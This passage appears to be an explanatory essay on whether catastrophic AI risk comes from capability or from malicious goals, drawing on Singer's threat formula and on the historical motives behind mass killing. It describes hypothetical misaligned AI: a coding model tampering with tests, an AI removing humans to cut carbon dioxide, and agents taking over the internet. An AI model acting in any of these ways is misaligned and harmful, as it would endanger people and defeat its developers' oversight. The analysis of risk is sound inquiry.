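# Does Catastrophic AI Risk Depend on Capability or on Malicious Goals?

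## What the question asks

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause millions of deaths, societal collapse on a similar scale, or human extinction. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about its source. Some attribute it to capability, meaning how much AI systems can do, and others to the goals those systems acquire or to the people who use them.

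The disagreement drew wide public attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026) reported both posts in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) might be able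 to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

Many of the replies conceded that AI could do harm but blamed people for it. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) expected humans to use AI to oppress and kill one another, and thought it far less likely that an AI would set out to exterminate humanity. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026) told readers to worry about the humans behind the bots. *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026) held that what large technology companies already do is bad enough. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. These four writers are journalists and critics, but according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), many AI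 researchers who think about nuclear war also fear people, nations or groups using AI against their adversaries more than they fear AI agents deciding to end humanity.

The dispute is about more than the probability of an AI doomsday. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gathered estimates of that probability as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thought doomsday much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said 10–20% and described all such figures as gut feelings. The estimates also cover different events, since by "doom" some people mean literal extinction and others mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. One survey that Scribner charted asked experts about separate causes of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. They gave 21.5%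 to dangerous AI capabilities and 21% to cyberattacks and weapons, a gap much too small to settle who is right.

### Terms

Some writers in this debate use words such as "rogue" and "malicious" for a system that ignores its instructions, while others use them for a system that hates people. This causes a lot of confusion, so a few definitions are needed to distinguish the cases.

- *Capability* is what a system or person is able to bring about, whatever they want. A locksmith has the capability to burgle the whole street and never does.
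- A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. A chess program steers towards checkmate.
- *Malice* is wanting others to come to harm for its own sake, as in sadism, hatred or revenge. A man who burns down a house because he wants the family inside to suffer acts from malice.
- *Instrumental harm* is harm that someone does knowingly as a means to something else. A man who burns down the same house for the insurance money, knowing that the family is asleep upstairs, does instrumental harm.
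- *Indifference* is giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to others. A factory owner who empties waste into a river and never thinks about the town downstream is indifferent to it.
- *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. A coding model that learns to tamper with the tests, when its developers wanted working software, is misaligned.
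- *Misuse* is a person's use of a working AI system to do harm on purpose. In 2025 hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).
- A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, or a comparable breakdown of society. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be one.

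An *existential catastrophe*, the narrower and worse case, is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future.

People can misuse AI without malice. For example, a state that uses AI to break into foreign agencies and steal secrets is misusing it, though its officers may not hate anyone.

"Goal" is the term most likely to mislead, because people's goals come with feelings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoided this problem in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict where the car will end up, even if your friend had started from a different house. Yudkowsky called a system an *optimization process* if it steers the future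 into a small target region in this way. Natural selection is one, and it has no feelings. To say that an AI has a goal in this sense is to predict where its behaviour will lead, whether or not it has an inner life.

### Capability times intent

Security analysts have long had a formula for the relation between what an adversary can do and what it means to do. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on the arms race of the Cold War:

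*Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent*

Singer multiplies the two factors, so if either is zero, the threat is zero. If he had added them, a well-armed friend would still count as a threat. France, for example, has nuclear weapons that could destroy London, but few people in London worry about them.

Singer was writing about disarmament, and he proposed reducing the first factor by having states hand their weapons over to the custody of the United Nations. States did not do this, but Greenhough points out that the second factor, intent, eventually fell when the Soviet Union collapsed, while the weapons remained. Defence analysts still use the formula.

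The formula suits a rival state for several reasons. Missiles stay in their silos until a government orders a launch. Analysts can usually study the history of that government's interests, so they can estimate its intent and its capability from separate evidence. And a state with no hostile intent toward its neighbour rarely destroys it by accident while pursuing other goals. This last condition is so common among states that the formula doesn't include it.

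Reading "intent" as "malice" causes problems. Singer's word does not require that reading, since a government can plan an invasion for oil or a port, but it is an easy mistake to make. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, describes models of international relations that treat intent as a scale from good will to malice. Indifference would fall in the middle of such a scale. If the midpoint counts as zero, an indifferent party poses no threat however capable it is. That is a tolerable approximation for a neighbouring state but could be fatal with a very capable AI. An AI indifferent to people might still remake its surroundings in pursuit of some goal, which would endanger anyone whose survival depended on those surroundings.

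So the second factor has to be broader than ill will. A goal that conflicts with human survival is enough, whether the goal belongs to the system or to a person directing it. Accidents need a term of their own, because they involve no harmful goal. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a related point about vocabulary: "threat modeling", the usual phrase in cybersecurity, implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. A rough repair of Singer's formula would be:

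*P(catastrophe) ≈ P(capability) × P(conflicting goal | capability) + P(accident)*

Here P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given". The first term multiplies the chance that a system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe by the chance that such a system acts on a goal that conflicts with human survival. Malice is only one way for the second factor to be high. Capability also raises the accident term, since a fault in a weak system kills few people. AI researchers use the word *propensity* for a particular system's tendency to use a capability in a given way when it has the chance. The word fits better than "intent" because it doesn't imply a motive.

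The bar in the middle marks a difference from the Cold War case. Analysts can treat a state's capability and motive as roughly separate, but an AI system's capability may change what it steers towards. Yudkowsky saw this in 2008 and called the division useful but anthropomorphic.

### Atoms and anthills

The best-known short statement that catastrophe does not require malice comes from the same chapter. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but you are made of atoms that it "can use for something else". The sentence comes at the end of an argument that assumes an enormous capability. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had gained molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could use it to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI would kill everyone, whether or not it hated them, unless it chose its plans with regard for their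 effects on living things. The logic seems right, but the argument is much weaker as a forecast because it depends on a technology that Yudkowsky could only sketch.

The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in 2015 that the real risk from AI "isn't malice but competence". He was replying to a teacher of AI whose students assumed that the danger was an evil machine, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the reply in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking gave the example that few people step on ants out of spite, but someone in charge of a hydroelectric project will flood a valley with an anthill in it. Similarly, he argued, a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own.

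In Hawking's image, the ants die as a side effect, because the engineer would build the same dam if the valley had no ants. In Yudkowsky's, people are used as raw material. Hinton has since described a case in which getting rid of people is the method. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which concludes that the best way to do it is to remove the humans. This is instrumental harm by a system with no ill will toward anyone.

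Yudkowsky thought the same was true of human disasters. Many of the first communists were idealists who expected their revolution to shorten working hours and make people happy. He concluded that people can cause huge catastrophes without being evil or even unusually stupid, and that those who assume otherwise will look at themselves, see no evil, and decide that it could never happen to them.

None of this shows that a capable AI *would* have a goal that conflicts with human survival. Yudkowsky gave the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" to any argument that goes straight from what an AI could do to what it will do, for example that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. His list of examples begins with the argument that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, which gives no reason to expect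 that the AI would do so.

Franzen argues in the opposite direction, that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race will also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. In the repaired formula, the second factor would then shrink as the first grows. Hinton's example gives the idea some support. He said that a moderately intelligent system asked to reduce carbon dioxide might settle on removing people, whereas a really smart one would work out that whoever asked wanted a better world for people to live in. But working out what people want is a capability, and a system also needs a goal to act on it. Hinton himself did not think the problem solved, because he said the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal they receive. Franzen's claim repeats the giant cheesecake error with a friendly outcome, because it infers what an AI will value from how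 intelligent it is. The claim might turn out to be true, but intelligence alone does not make it so. Franzen also argues that people would have other powerful AIs on their side in a fight. This second defence does not rely on the first claim and depends on how capabilities are distributed.

### Two questions

This debate mixes two questions. The first is whether malice is necessary for catastrophe. The second is whether AI could do more harm than the worst that people have done on purpose.

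The first question is about motive and the second is about how much harm is possible, so an answer to one does not settle the other. Someone can accept everything Hawking wrote about the anthill and still expect an indifferent AI to do less harm than the worst human crimes, reasoning that people driven by hatred hunt down survivors, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to. Someone else can believe that only malicious people will ever cause a catastrophe with AI, and that AI will help them do far more harm than their predecessors did. The answer to the second question also depends on how harm is measured. An AI that killed everyone within an hour would cause more deaths than any atrocity in history, but might well not be crueler.

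If today's models show no sign of malicious goals, we have less reason to worry about malice, but we still don't know what a more capable system with some other goal would do.

For the first question, it helps to sort harms by what causes them when intent does not. Chin sorts AI risks along several dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from a system's competence or its failure, and whether its source is a human or an AI. This is useful in practice because different sources call for different defences. Chin lists customer identity checks as a measure against misuse and analysis of past failures as one against accidents. Both would do little about a competent system with a conflicting goal of its own.

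The categories in the table below are not always easy to tell apart. Anthropic blocked a request for help with research into mutations that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. ABC News notes that the same research could also help develop vaccines, so the request alone was not enough to tell whether the sender was malicious. Many people would also do the same harm as the table's "malicious person", but for money, territory or victory. The malicious AI is familiar from films, but it is not usually what researchers have in mind when they fear extinction through misalignment.

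| Source of harm | What takes the place of "intent" | Example | Who wants people to suffer harm for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious person | A person's wish to harm others | Someone who hates humanity uses a capable model to design and release a pathogen | The person |
| Malicious AI | The system's own goal of harming people | An AI seeks human suffering as an end in itself | The AI |
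| AI with other goals | A goal that conflicts with human survival | An AI removes people in order to reduce carbon dioxide | No one |
| No one intending harm | Nothing; a fault or an unforeseen interaction is enough | Automated systems turn a small disruption into the collapse of a global supply chain | No one |

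## The worst harm people have done, and their motives

If catastrophe requires malice, the worst episodes in human history should all involve people who wanted others to suffer. Wars, famines and conquests have killed hundreds of millions of people, and historians often know a good deal about what those responsible intended.

### Death tolls

Many of the popular death tolls go back to Matthew White, a librarian who collected published estimates for what he considered the hundred deadliest episodes in history. He set the minimum at 300,000 deaths, according to Defense Media Network. *Atrocitology* (White, 2012) ranks wars, conquests, slave trades and dictatorships on a single list. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher for the foundation Open Philanthropy, began making his own estimates from scholarly sources and noticed that they were usually close to White's, so he started from White's numbers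 and checked the reasoning behind each one. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, he also calculated the share of the world's population that each episode killed.

Six of the eight rows in the table below use White's death tolls and Muehlhauser's percentages. The other two use estimates common among historians, because White treats Mao Zedong's 27 years in power as one episode (40 million dead, 1.6% of the world) and has no separate entry for the Holocaust. Their percentages are based on the same population series. The Holocaust's victims are also included in the Second World War total.

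| Episode | Deaths | Range of estimates | Share of world population | Main causes of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 66 million | 50–85 million | 2.9% | Combat, massacre, bombing, hunger |
| Conquests of Genghis Khan, 1206–27 | 37.5 million | 4–40 million | 9.5% | Massacre, siege, famine |
| Great Leap Forward, 1958–61 | 30 million | 15–45 million | 1.0% | Famine from policy |
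| Taiping war, 1850–64 | 20 million | 20–70 million | 1.6% | Famine and disease, then combat and massacre |
| Stalin's rule, 1928–53 | 20 million | 9 million to well over 20 million | 1.0% | Famine, labour camps, execution |
| Atlantic slave trade, 1452–1807 | 16 million | 2 million (sea crossing only) upwards | 3.8% | Disease and ill-treatment |
| Colonisation of the Americas, from 1492 | 15 million | 8–80 million | 3.3% | Disease, then war and forced labour |
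| Holocaust, 1941–45 | 6 million | 5–6 million | 0.3% | Shooting, gassing, starvation |

The percentages for the slave trade and the Americas can mislead because they are centuries of deaths divided by the population at the start. Muehlhauser left both out of his ranking, which he limited to events of three decades or less. Genghis Khan's conquests rank second on that list, just behind the Black Death, which nobody planned and which killed about 9.7% of the world's population.

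White counts accidental deaths together with deliberate ones because he finds it "unseemly to bicker" about which victims deserve more pity. That rule is humane, but it means nobody can infer a motive from the size of a death toll.

### Why the older figures are weak

Even for the Second World War, estimates differ by tens of millions. Muehlhauser found that most historians in White's own collection put the toll below 55 million, with a median estimate of 50 million, while Wikipedia at the time gave 65 to 85 million. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) puts the two world wars and the Great Leap Forward together at 100–115 million dead. It does not think anyone can establish more precisely how many people died from fighting, massacre, ill-treatment, or hunger and disease.

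For earlier centuries there is a more basic problem, which is that nobody counted the dead. Historians often start from counts of the living and subtract. Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025), in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, reviewed dozens of uses of this method. In its simplest form the death toll *D* is

*D = (P₁ − P₂) + B + M − N*

where *P₁* and *P₂* are the population before and after the crisis, *B* is the number of births in between, *M* is net migration into the area, and *N* is the number of deaths that the crisis did not cause. Few historians of medieval China could put numbers to *B*, *M* and *N*, and the two population counts come from officials who were trying to collect taxes.

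The An Lushan rebellion, a civil war in eighth-century China, shows how badly estimates of death tolls can go wrong. The official population count fell by about 70% from before the war to after it, and early Western scholars concluded that 70% of the population had died. Gaddy and Gargiulo explain that the real toll was much smaller, and that the count fell so far because the war had wrecked the government's ability to find its taxpayers. White first listed 36 million dead. He later reasoned that the true loss might be nearer 26 million, then halved that to 13 million to be conservative. In GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?*, the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky found that the eighth century looks like the bloodiest on record if the toll was 36 million, but unremarkable if it was 13 million.

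The Taiping war, in which a Christian-inspired movement tried to overthrow the Qing dynasty, took place a thousand years later, but its death toll is almost as uncertain. A textbook chapter, *The Crisis Within*, gives 20 to 30 million. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) prefers the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 70 million. The toll is uncertain partly because usable population counts are so far apart. One Chinese team projected the population forward from 1851 to the end of the war, and back 47 years from 1911 to the same point, assuming growth of 0.31% a year in both projections.

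Gaddy and Gargiulo tested such assumptions with 2,773 comparisons from countries with good records. On average, the annual growth rate in one decade differed from the annual rate over the next five years by 0.32 percentage points. If the Taiping projection were wrong by that much for all 47 years, the estimate of how many people survived the war would change by about 15%, or 60 million people in a country of roughly 400 million. That is three times White's figure for everyone who died. Decades of faster and slower growth would partly cancel out over so long a period, so the real error is probably smaller, but it could still be large enough to double or halve the toll.

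The figure for Genghis Khan is weaker still, although it is the largest in the table as a share of humanity. Most of it comes from his war against the Jin dynasty of northern China, which his sons finished in 1234. In History Revealed's *The brutal brilliance of Genghis Khan*, the historian Frank McLynn explains that scholars arrive at 30 million deaths for that war by assuming it was similar to three other Chinese wars with tolls of about that size. One of the three is the An Lushan rebellion, at 26 million, so an error in the eighth-century tax registers also affects the estimate for this war. McLynn adds 2.5 million for Iran and Afghanistan, a million for Europe, and some smaller wars, for a total of 35–37 million, and says that any answer is guesswork. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, also by Karnofsky, mentions rival estimates of 11–15 million and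 4 million.

Medieval writers' death tolls are not very reliable, because the writers had reasons to exaggerate. Genghis Khan's grandson Hulagu claimed to have killed two million people when he conquered Baghdad, but *The Mongol Transformation of Afro-Eurasia* points out that he was writing to a French king he hoped to impress.

When sources gave conflicting numbers, White usually took the median. Book and Sword's *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology* criticizes this with the example of Timur, the fourteenth-century conqueror whose wars White lists at 17 million dead. That median came from seven newspaper articles about Uzbekistan and a book on the lost tribes of Israel by an eccentric clergyman, none of which gave a source for its number. The criticism seems fair. A median limits the effect of one wild guess among several good measurements, but it doesn't help when every number is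 a guess. White admitted he was "sometimes embarrassed" by where he had to find his statistics. Muehlhauser's check offers some reassurance, but he and White drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The twentieth-century rows are probably right to within a factor of two or so, but the Genghis Khan row could be wrong by a factor of nine. We can safely say that people have killed tens of millions of others on several occasions, but the figures are too uncertain to rank the episodes.

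### How the victims died

Wars make up four-fifths of White's hundred episodes. White uses this in *10 Deadliest Episodes In History (PHOTOS)* to reject the view, popular among some people who study atrocities, that oppressive governments kill more people than wars do. But many people in wars die of hunger or disease rather than in the fighting. The historian Lizzie Collingham estimated in *The Taste of War* that hunger and the diseases that come with it killed about 20 million people in the Second World War, roughly the number of military deaths. The military history site Weapons and Warfare attributes most deaths in the Taiping war to plague and famine, even though more than 100,000 people died in three days when government troops retook Nanjing.

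The Holocaust is at the other extreme, because German forces and their helpers intended to kill its victims. They shot or gassed most of them and starved many of the rest in ghettos.

In the colonization of the Americas, disease caused most of the deaths. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other infections to people who had no immunity, and epidemics often reached a community before any colonist did. The death toll depends on how many people lived there in 1491, and Book and Sword notes that expert estimates of that number differ by a factor of ten. The colonists did not understand germs and, with a few notorious exceptions, did not spread them on purpose, though many regarded the epidemics as convenient. They also seized land, destroyed food supplies and worked people to exhaustion in mines and on plantations, which left many of the sick with no chance of recovery.

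The slave trade did instrumental harm on an enormous scale. Traders had a direct financial interest in keeping their captives alive, but empty space below deck also lost them money, so they packed the ships to suit their profits. They forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships, and nearly 2 million of them died at sea. White's total of 16 million deaths must therefore include a great many in Africa during capture and in the Americas afterwards.

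Under Stalin, the secret police shot just over 680,000 people at the height of the terror in 1937 and 1938, and well over a million prisoners died in the labour camps. The famine of the early 1930s, which followed the forced collectivisation of farming, killed more people than the executions and the camps combined. Estimates of the famine deaths range from about 5.5 million to nearly 9 million.

The central figures in the table add up to about 205 million deaths, leaving out the Holocaust because the first row already includes it. The Taiping war, the Great Leap Forward and the Americas account for 65 million, mostly from famine and disease. Hunger in the Second World War adds 20 million, Stalin's famine perhaps 7 million and the slave trade up to 16 million. So about half of the deaths came from hunger, disease and neglect. The figures are too rough for a more precise estimate, but the share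 would be higher if it included the victims of Genghis Khan who starved, whose number is unknown.

However, the cause of death does not establish the motive. In 1941 German planners expected tens of millions of Soviet citizens to starve when the army took their food, and they saw this as an advantage of the plan. The German army also besieged Leningrad for more than two years to starve its people. A famine can be deliberate or the result of a mistake, and one that begins by mistake can continue because the people in charge will not stop it.

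### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao set out to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. Officials merged peasant households into huge communes, replaced family kitchens with canteens, and sent tens of millions of farm workers to dig reservoirs or smelt steel in backyard furnaces. With so many people away, part of that year's harvest rotted in the fields.

Local officials, competing to please their superiors, reported record crops anyway. The state based its grain quotas on these reports. The real harvest was much smaller, but collectors still took the quota, including food the peasants needed to live. Harvests fell again in 1959 and 1960. China went on exporting grain, and officials often stopped starving villagers from leaving to look for food.

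The planners wanted steel, the local officials wanted promotion or at least safety, and the grain collectors wanted to meet their quotas, so no step in this sequence required anyone to want peasants to die.

The death toll is still disputed. Some Chinese writers attribute the fall in the registered population between 1959 and 1961 to peasants who moved to the cities and dropped off the registers, but Gaddy and Gargiulo find this unconvincing. Most scholars accept that a famine killed between 15 and 45 million people. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million deaths after years of research in provincial archives.

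The argument over what the leaders knew is more bitter. In *Mao's Great Famine*, the historian Frank Dikötter argues that they knew a great deal and continued anyway. He gives the highest of the well-known death tolls, at least 45 million, and estimates that officials and militia beat or tortured 2.5 million of these people to death. One of his best-known pieces of evidence is Mao's remark at a March 1959 meeting that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics who read the minutes replied that Mao was talking about industrial projects and meant that the government should cancel half of them to finish the rest.

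The political scientist Thomas Bernstein took a middle position. In his account, Mao did respond to early reports of hunger, and in the winter of 1958–59 he told officials to moderate their demands. Then in the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao took this as a personal attack, dismissed Peng and began a purge of supposed rightists. After that, few officials dared to report hunger, Mao showed little wish to hear about it, and deaths peaked in 1960.

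Bernstein's version seems the most plausible, because it explains why the policy softened and then hardened again. It also means that no single word for motive describes the whole famine. In 1958 the leaders were reckless and badly informed. By 1960 the senior ones had been warned enough that their ignorance was partly their own fault, and they were prepared to accept other people's deaths for the sake of the policy. That is indifference, or instrumental harm where an official knew what a quota would do to a village. It is not malice, although the beatings that Dikötter describes show that some of the people who enforced the policy were cruel. The famine is the closest episode in the table to Hawking's flooded anthill.

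### The people who did the killing

Private murder, where personal hatred is a common motive, accounts for far fewer deaths than organised violence. Cold Takes averaged the deaths from the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao over the twentieth century and got about 50 per 100,000 people a year. That is roughly the murder rate in the most dangerous countries today and about eight times the world average. Killing on this scale needs a great many participants, which raises the question of what motivated them.

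The psychologist Roy Baumeister tried to answer this in a 1997 book, *Evil*. He found four main roots of cruelty and violence:

- People harm others as a means to something else, such as money, land or power.
- People with a high opinion of themselves lash out when someone threatens it.
- People who believe in a noble cause come to think that it permits or demands violence.
- Some people enjoy hurting others.

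The last of these is sadism, which Baumeister thought was by far the rarest. He estimated that around 5 or 6% of perpetrators get real pleasure from cruelty. This estimate is rough and relies heavily on what perpetrators told researchers, and they had an obvious reason not to admit to pleasure. But the true share would have to be several times higher for sadists to be a majority.

The best-known case study is the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), which follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, received orders to kill the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, except for men fit for labour. In tears, Trapp told the battalion that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out, and about a dozen did. The others shot some 1,500 people that day, mostly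 women, children and the old. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

Browning found a minority of eager killers, a larger group who did what their officers asked, and a group who refused or evaded the killing, which he estimated at 10 to 20%. Those who refused suffered no serious punishment, so fear of their officers cannot explain what the others did. Browning attributed much of the killing to conformity, since the men did not want to look weak or leave the killing to their comrades. He also found that they got used to it. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, who studied many of the same court records, argued instead in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany. Most historians have sided with Browning, though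 many now give anti-Jewish propaganda more weight than he first did.

Browning drew on an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who published his first results in 1963. Milgram recruited 40 men in New Haven for what he told them was a study of memory. Each man had to read word pairs to a "learner" in another room and give him an electric shock for every mistake, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using four scripted phrases, each firmer than the last. Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled and begged to stop, which suggests they were not enjoying it.

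Milgram took this as evidence that ordinary people will do terrible things when an authority tells them to. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think he misread it. Only the last of the four phrases was a direct order, telling the man he had no choice. In a partial replication by Jerry Burger, which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, every participant who heard that order refused to continue. Appeals to the needs of the experiment worked much better. Haslam and Reicher conclude that the men went on because they believed in the project and thought they were helping science, which the two call engaged followership. Their reading also fits Milgram's variations on the experiment. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, for example, only about a fifth of participants went to the end. Some participants later said they had suspected the shocks were fake,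 so the 65% probably overstates how many people would go to the end if they knew the shocks were real.

On both accounts, the men did not want to hurt the learner, but the accounts suggest different ways to prevent such behaviour. People who obey blindly need to be taught to defy authority, while people committed to a cause need to be persuaded that it is wrong.

Alan Fiske and Tage Rai went further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They reviewed practices from duels and blood feuds to torture and genocide, and argued that most people who commit violence feel that it is right. In their theory, people use violence to create or repair social relationships. A father beats a son to enforce respect, a clan kills to take revenge, and a nation kills to rid itself of people it regards as a contamination. The theory explains why so many perpetrators are proud of what they did. It works less well for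 robbery or the slave trade, which profit alone can explain, and researchers may mistake the excuses people give afterwards for the reasons they had at the time.

Malice matters even without sadism. Someone who kills out of hatred or revenge is malicious even if they take no pleasure in it and feel it is just. Such people fit easily within Fiske and Rai's theory. The Holocaust required hatred, though not sadism. Many of the men at Józefów might never have harmed a Jew without orders, and some were sick at what they were doing. But the orders came from a leadership that wanted the Jews of Europe dead and went on killing them even when it needed the trains and the labour for the war.

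The conquests of Genghis Khan caused the largest human-caused loss of life in the table as a share of humanity, but the case for malice is much weaker. McLynn sees no sign of "mindless or psychopathic cruelty" in him and describes the slaughter as policy. The Mongols numbered at most two million and could not sustain heavy losses, so they offered each city a choice between surrender and death. They usually treated a city fairly well if it surrendered at once, which is not how people behave when they want their enemies to suffer. Other historians add that the Mongols hated walled cities, or believed that their god had promised them the world and that resistance was blasphemy. Even so, the slaughter may have been mainly a way to save soldiers.

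### Leaders

The strongest case that intent matters concerns rulers. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with unusually cruel and self-centred personalities caused some of the greatest disasters in history, and that keeping such people out of power would make the future safer. They describe these personalities using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (boldness combined with a lack of empathy and guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain).

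Their evidence on Hitler, Stalin and Mao comes from biographers. Stalin turned on his old friends, gave detailed instructions on how to torture prisoners and ordered that their families watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture and acting out what his victims had gone through. After German officers tried to kill him in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and the executions filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he "loved the film" and watched it over and over.

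The quality of this evidence varies. Much of the material on Mao, for example, comes from a hostile biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many specialists distrust. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that historians search for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook it in leaders who did good, which would produce an apparent link between cruel personalities and large death tolls even if there were none.

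Althaus and Baumann's "malevolence" also covers more than malice. A narcissist might starve a province to protect his reputation without wanting anyone to starve. Of the four traits, only sadism is a wish for others to suffer, while the other three mostly remove what holds people back from harming others. A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, treats malevolence as a matter of degree and adds that people with these traits can have sincere moral convictions. This makes the theory more believable, since dictators no longer have to see themselves as villains for it to be true, but it also means that much of what Althaus and Baumann describe is extreme indifference.

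The main rival explanation is ideology. Althaus and Baumann accept that fascism, violent communism and religious fanaticism have plausibly affected history much more than the personalities of individual leaders. They also accept that a violent and lawless political system favours people who are willing to betray and murder their rivals, and that power may make people worse. But personality and ideology are hard to separate. In surveys, people with dark traits are more likely to endorse political violence and extremist movements, and a leader can make a doctrine more lethal, as Stalin did with Marxism. Althaus and Baumann also argue that psychopathy strongly predicts ordinary murder, including cold and calculated murder, so it would be odd if it played no part in mass murder. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a dictator, unlike a murderer, needs the help of thousands of people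 who are not psychopaths.

A better test is to ask what someone else would have done with the same power. Nobody can run this experiment, but a few natural experiments come close. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing of the change had little to do with the state of the country. They found that economic growth often shifted afterwards, most strongly in autocracies. Growth is very different from mass killing, but the result is evidence against the idea that leaders are interchangeable.

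The Soviet Union offers closer comparisons. Althaus and Baumann point out that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. Khrushchev released huge numbers of political prisoners within a few years of Stalin's death, although he sent tanks into Hungary. Neither man had Stalin's power, which could also help explain why they did less harm. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964, which nobody could have done to Stalin. But Khrushchev faced those limits partly because he had stopped killing his colleagues.

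Comparing two Soviet famines avoids some of this difficulty. In 1921, after years of war and forced grain seizures under Lenin, famine struck the Volga region and killed around five million people. Lenin was ruthless and had ordered many executions, but his government let in an American relief agency, which at its peak fed about ten million people a day. In 1932 and 1933, Stalin denied that there was a famine, exported grain during it, and had the police turn back peasants who tried to leave the worst areas. The same party was in power both times, with much the same beliefs. Lenin's government was weaker and needed foreign help more, which explains part of the difference, but not why Stalin stopped starving peasants from leaving.

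Mao's personality may have mattered less to how China's famine began than to his refusal to stop it. Most of his senior colleagues supported the Great Leap Forward at the start, so a different chairman from the same circle might well have begun a famine too. But Peng spoke up in 1959, and once the scale of the disaster was clear, Liu Shaoqi and others pushed for a retreat. In 1962 Liu told a large party conference that the causes were mostly human error. With either man in charge, the famine would probably have ended sooner, and millions of people might have lived.

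Historians have argued for decades about whether there could have been a Holocaust without Hitler. Some stress the competition among Nazi officials, who proposed ever more radical measures to win his favour. But those officials knew he hated Jews and were competing to satisfy that hatred, and it is hard to name another German politician with a realistic chance of power in 1933 who would have tried to kill every Jew in Europe. A conservative or military dictator would probably have persecuted Jews, and might have started a war over Poland.

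Changing the leader makes less difference in other rows of the table. McLynn thinks Genghis Khan exceeded the other conquerors of his age "in degree but not in kind", so another khan with the same cavalry might have destroyed cities on a similar scale. The Atlantic slave trade had no leader to replace. It lasted three and a half centuries under dozens of governments, and the kings, investors and ship's captains who kept it going must have ranged in character from sadistic to devout.

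## Whether past atrocities show the limit of possible harm

Someone could argue from this record that something about human societies may stop harm from growing past a certain point. Many rulers have had large armies, bitter enemies and decades in power, and since the 1950s a few have also had large nuclear arsenals, yet none has come close to killing everyone. The war with the most deaths killed about 3% of humanity, and the conquests of Genghis Khan killed perhaps a tenth. AI systems learn mostly from what people have written, so on this view they would inherit the human range of behaviour, including its limits.

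### The imitation argument

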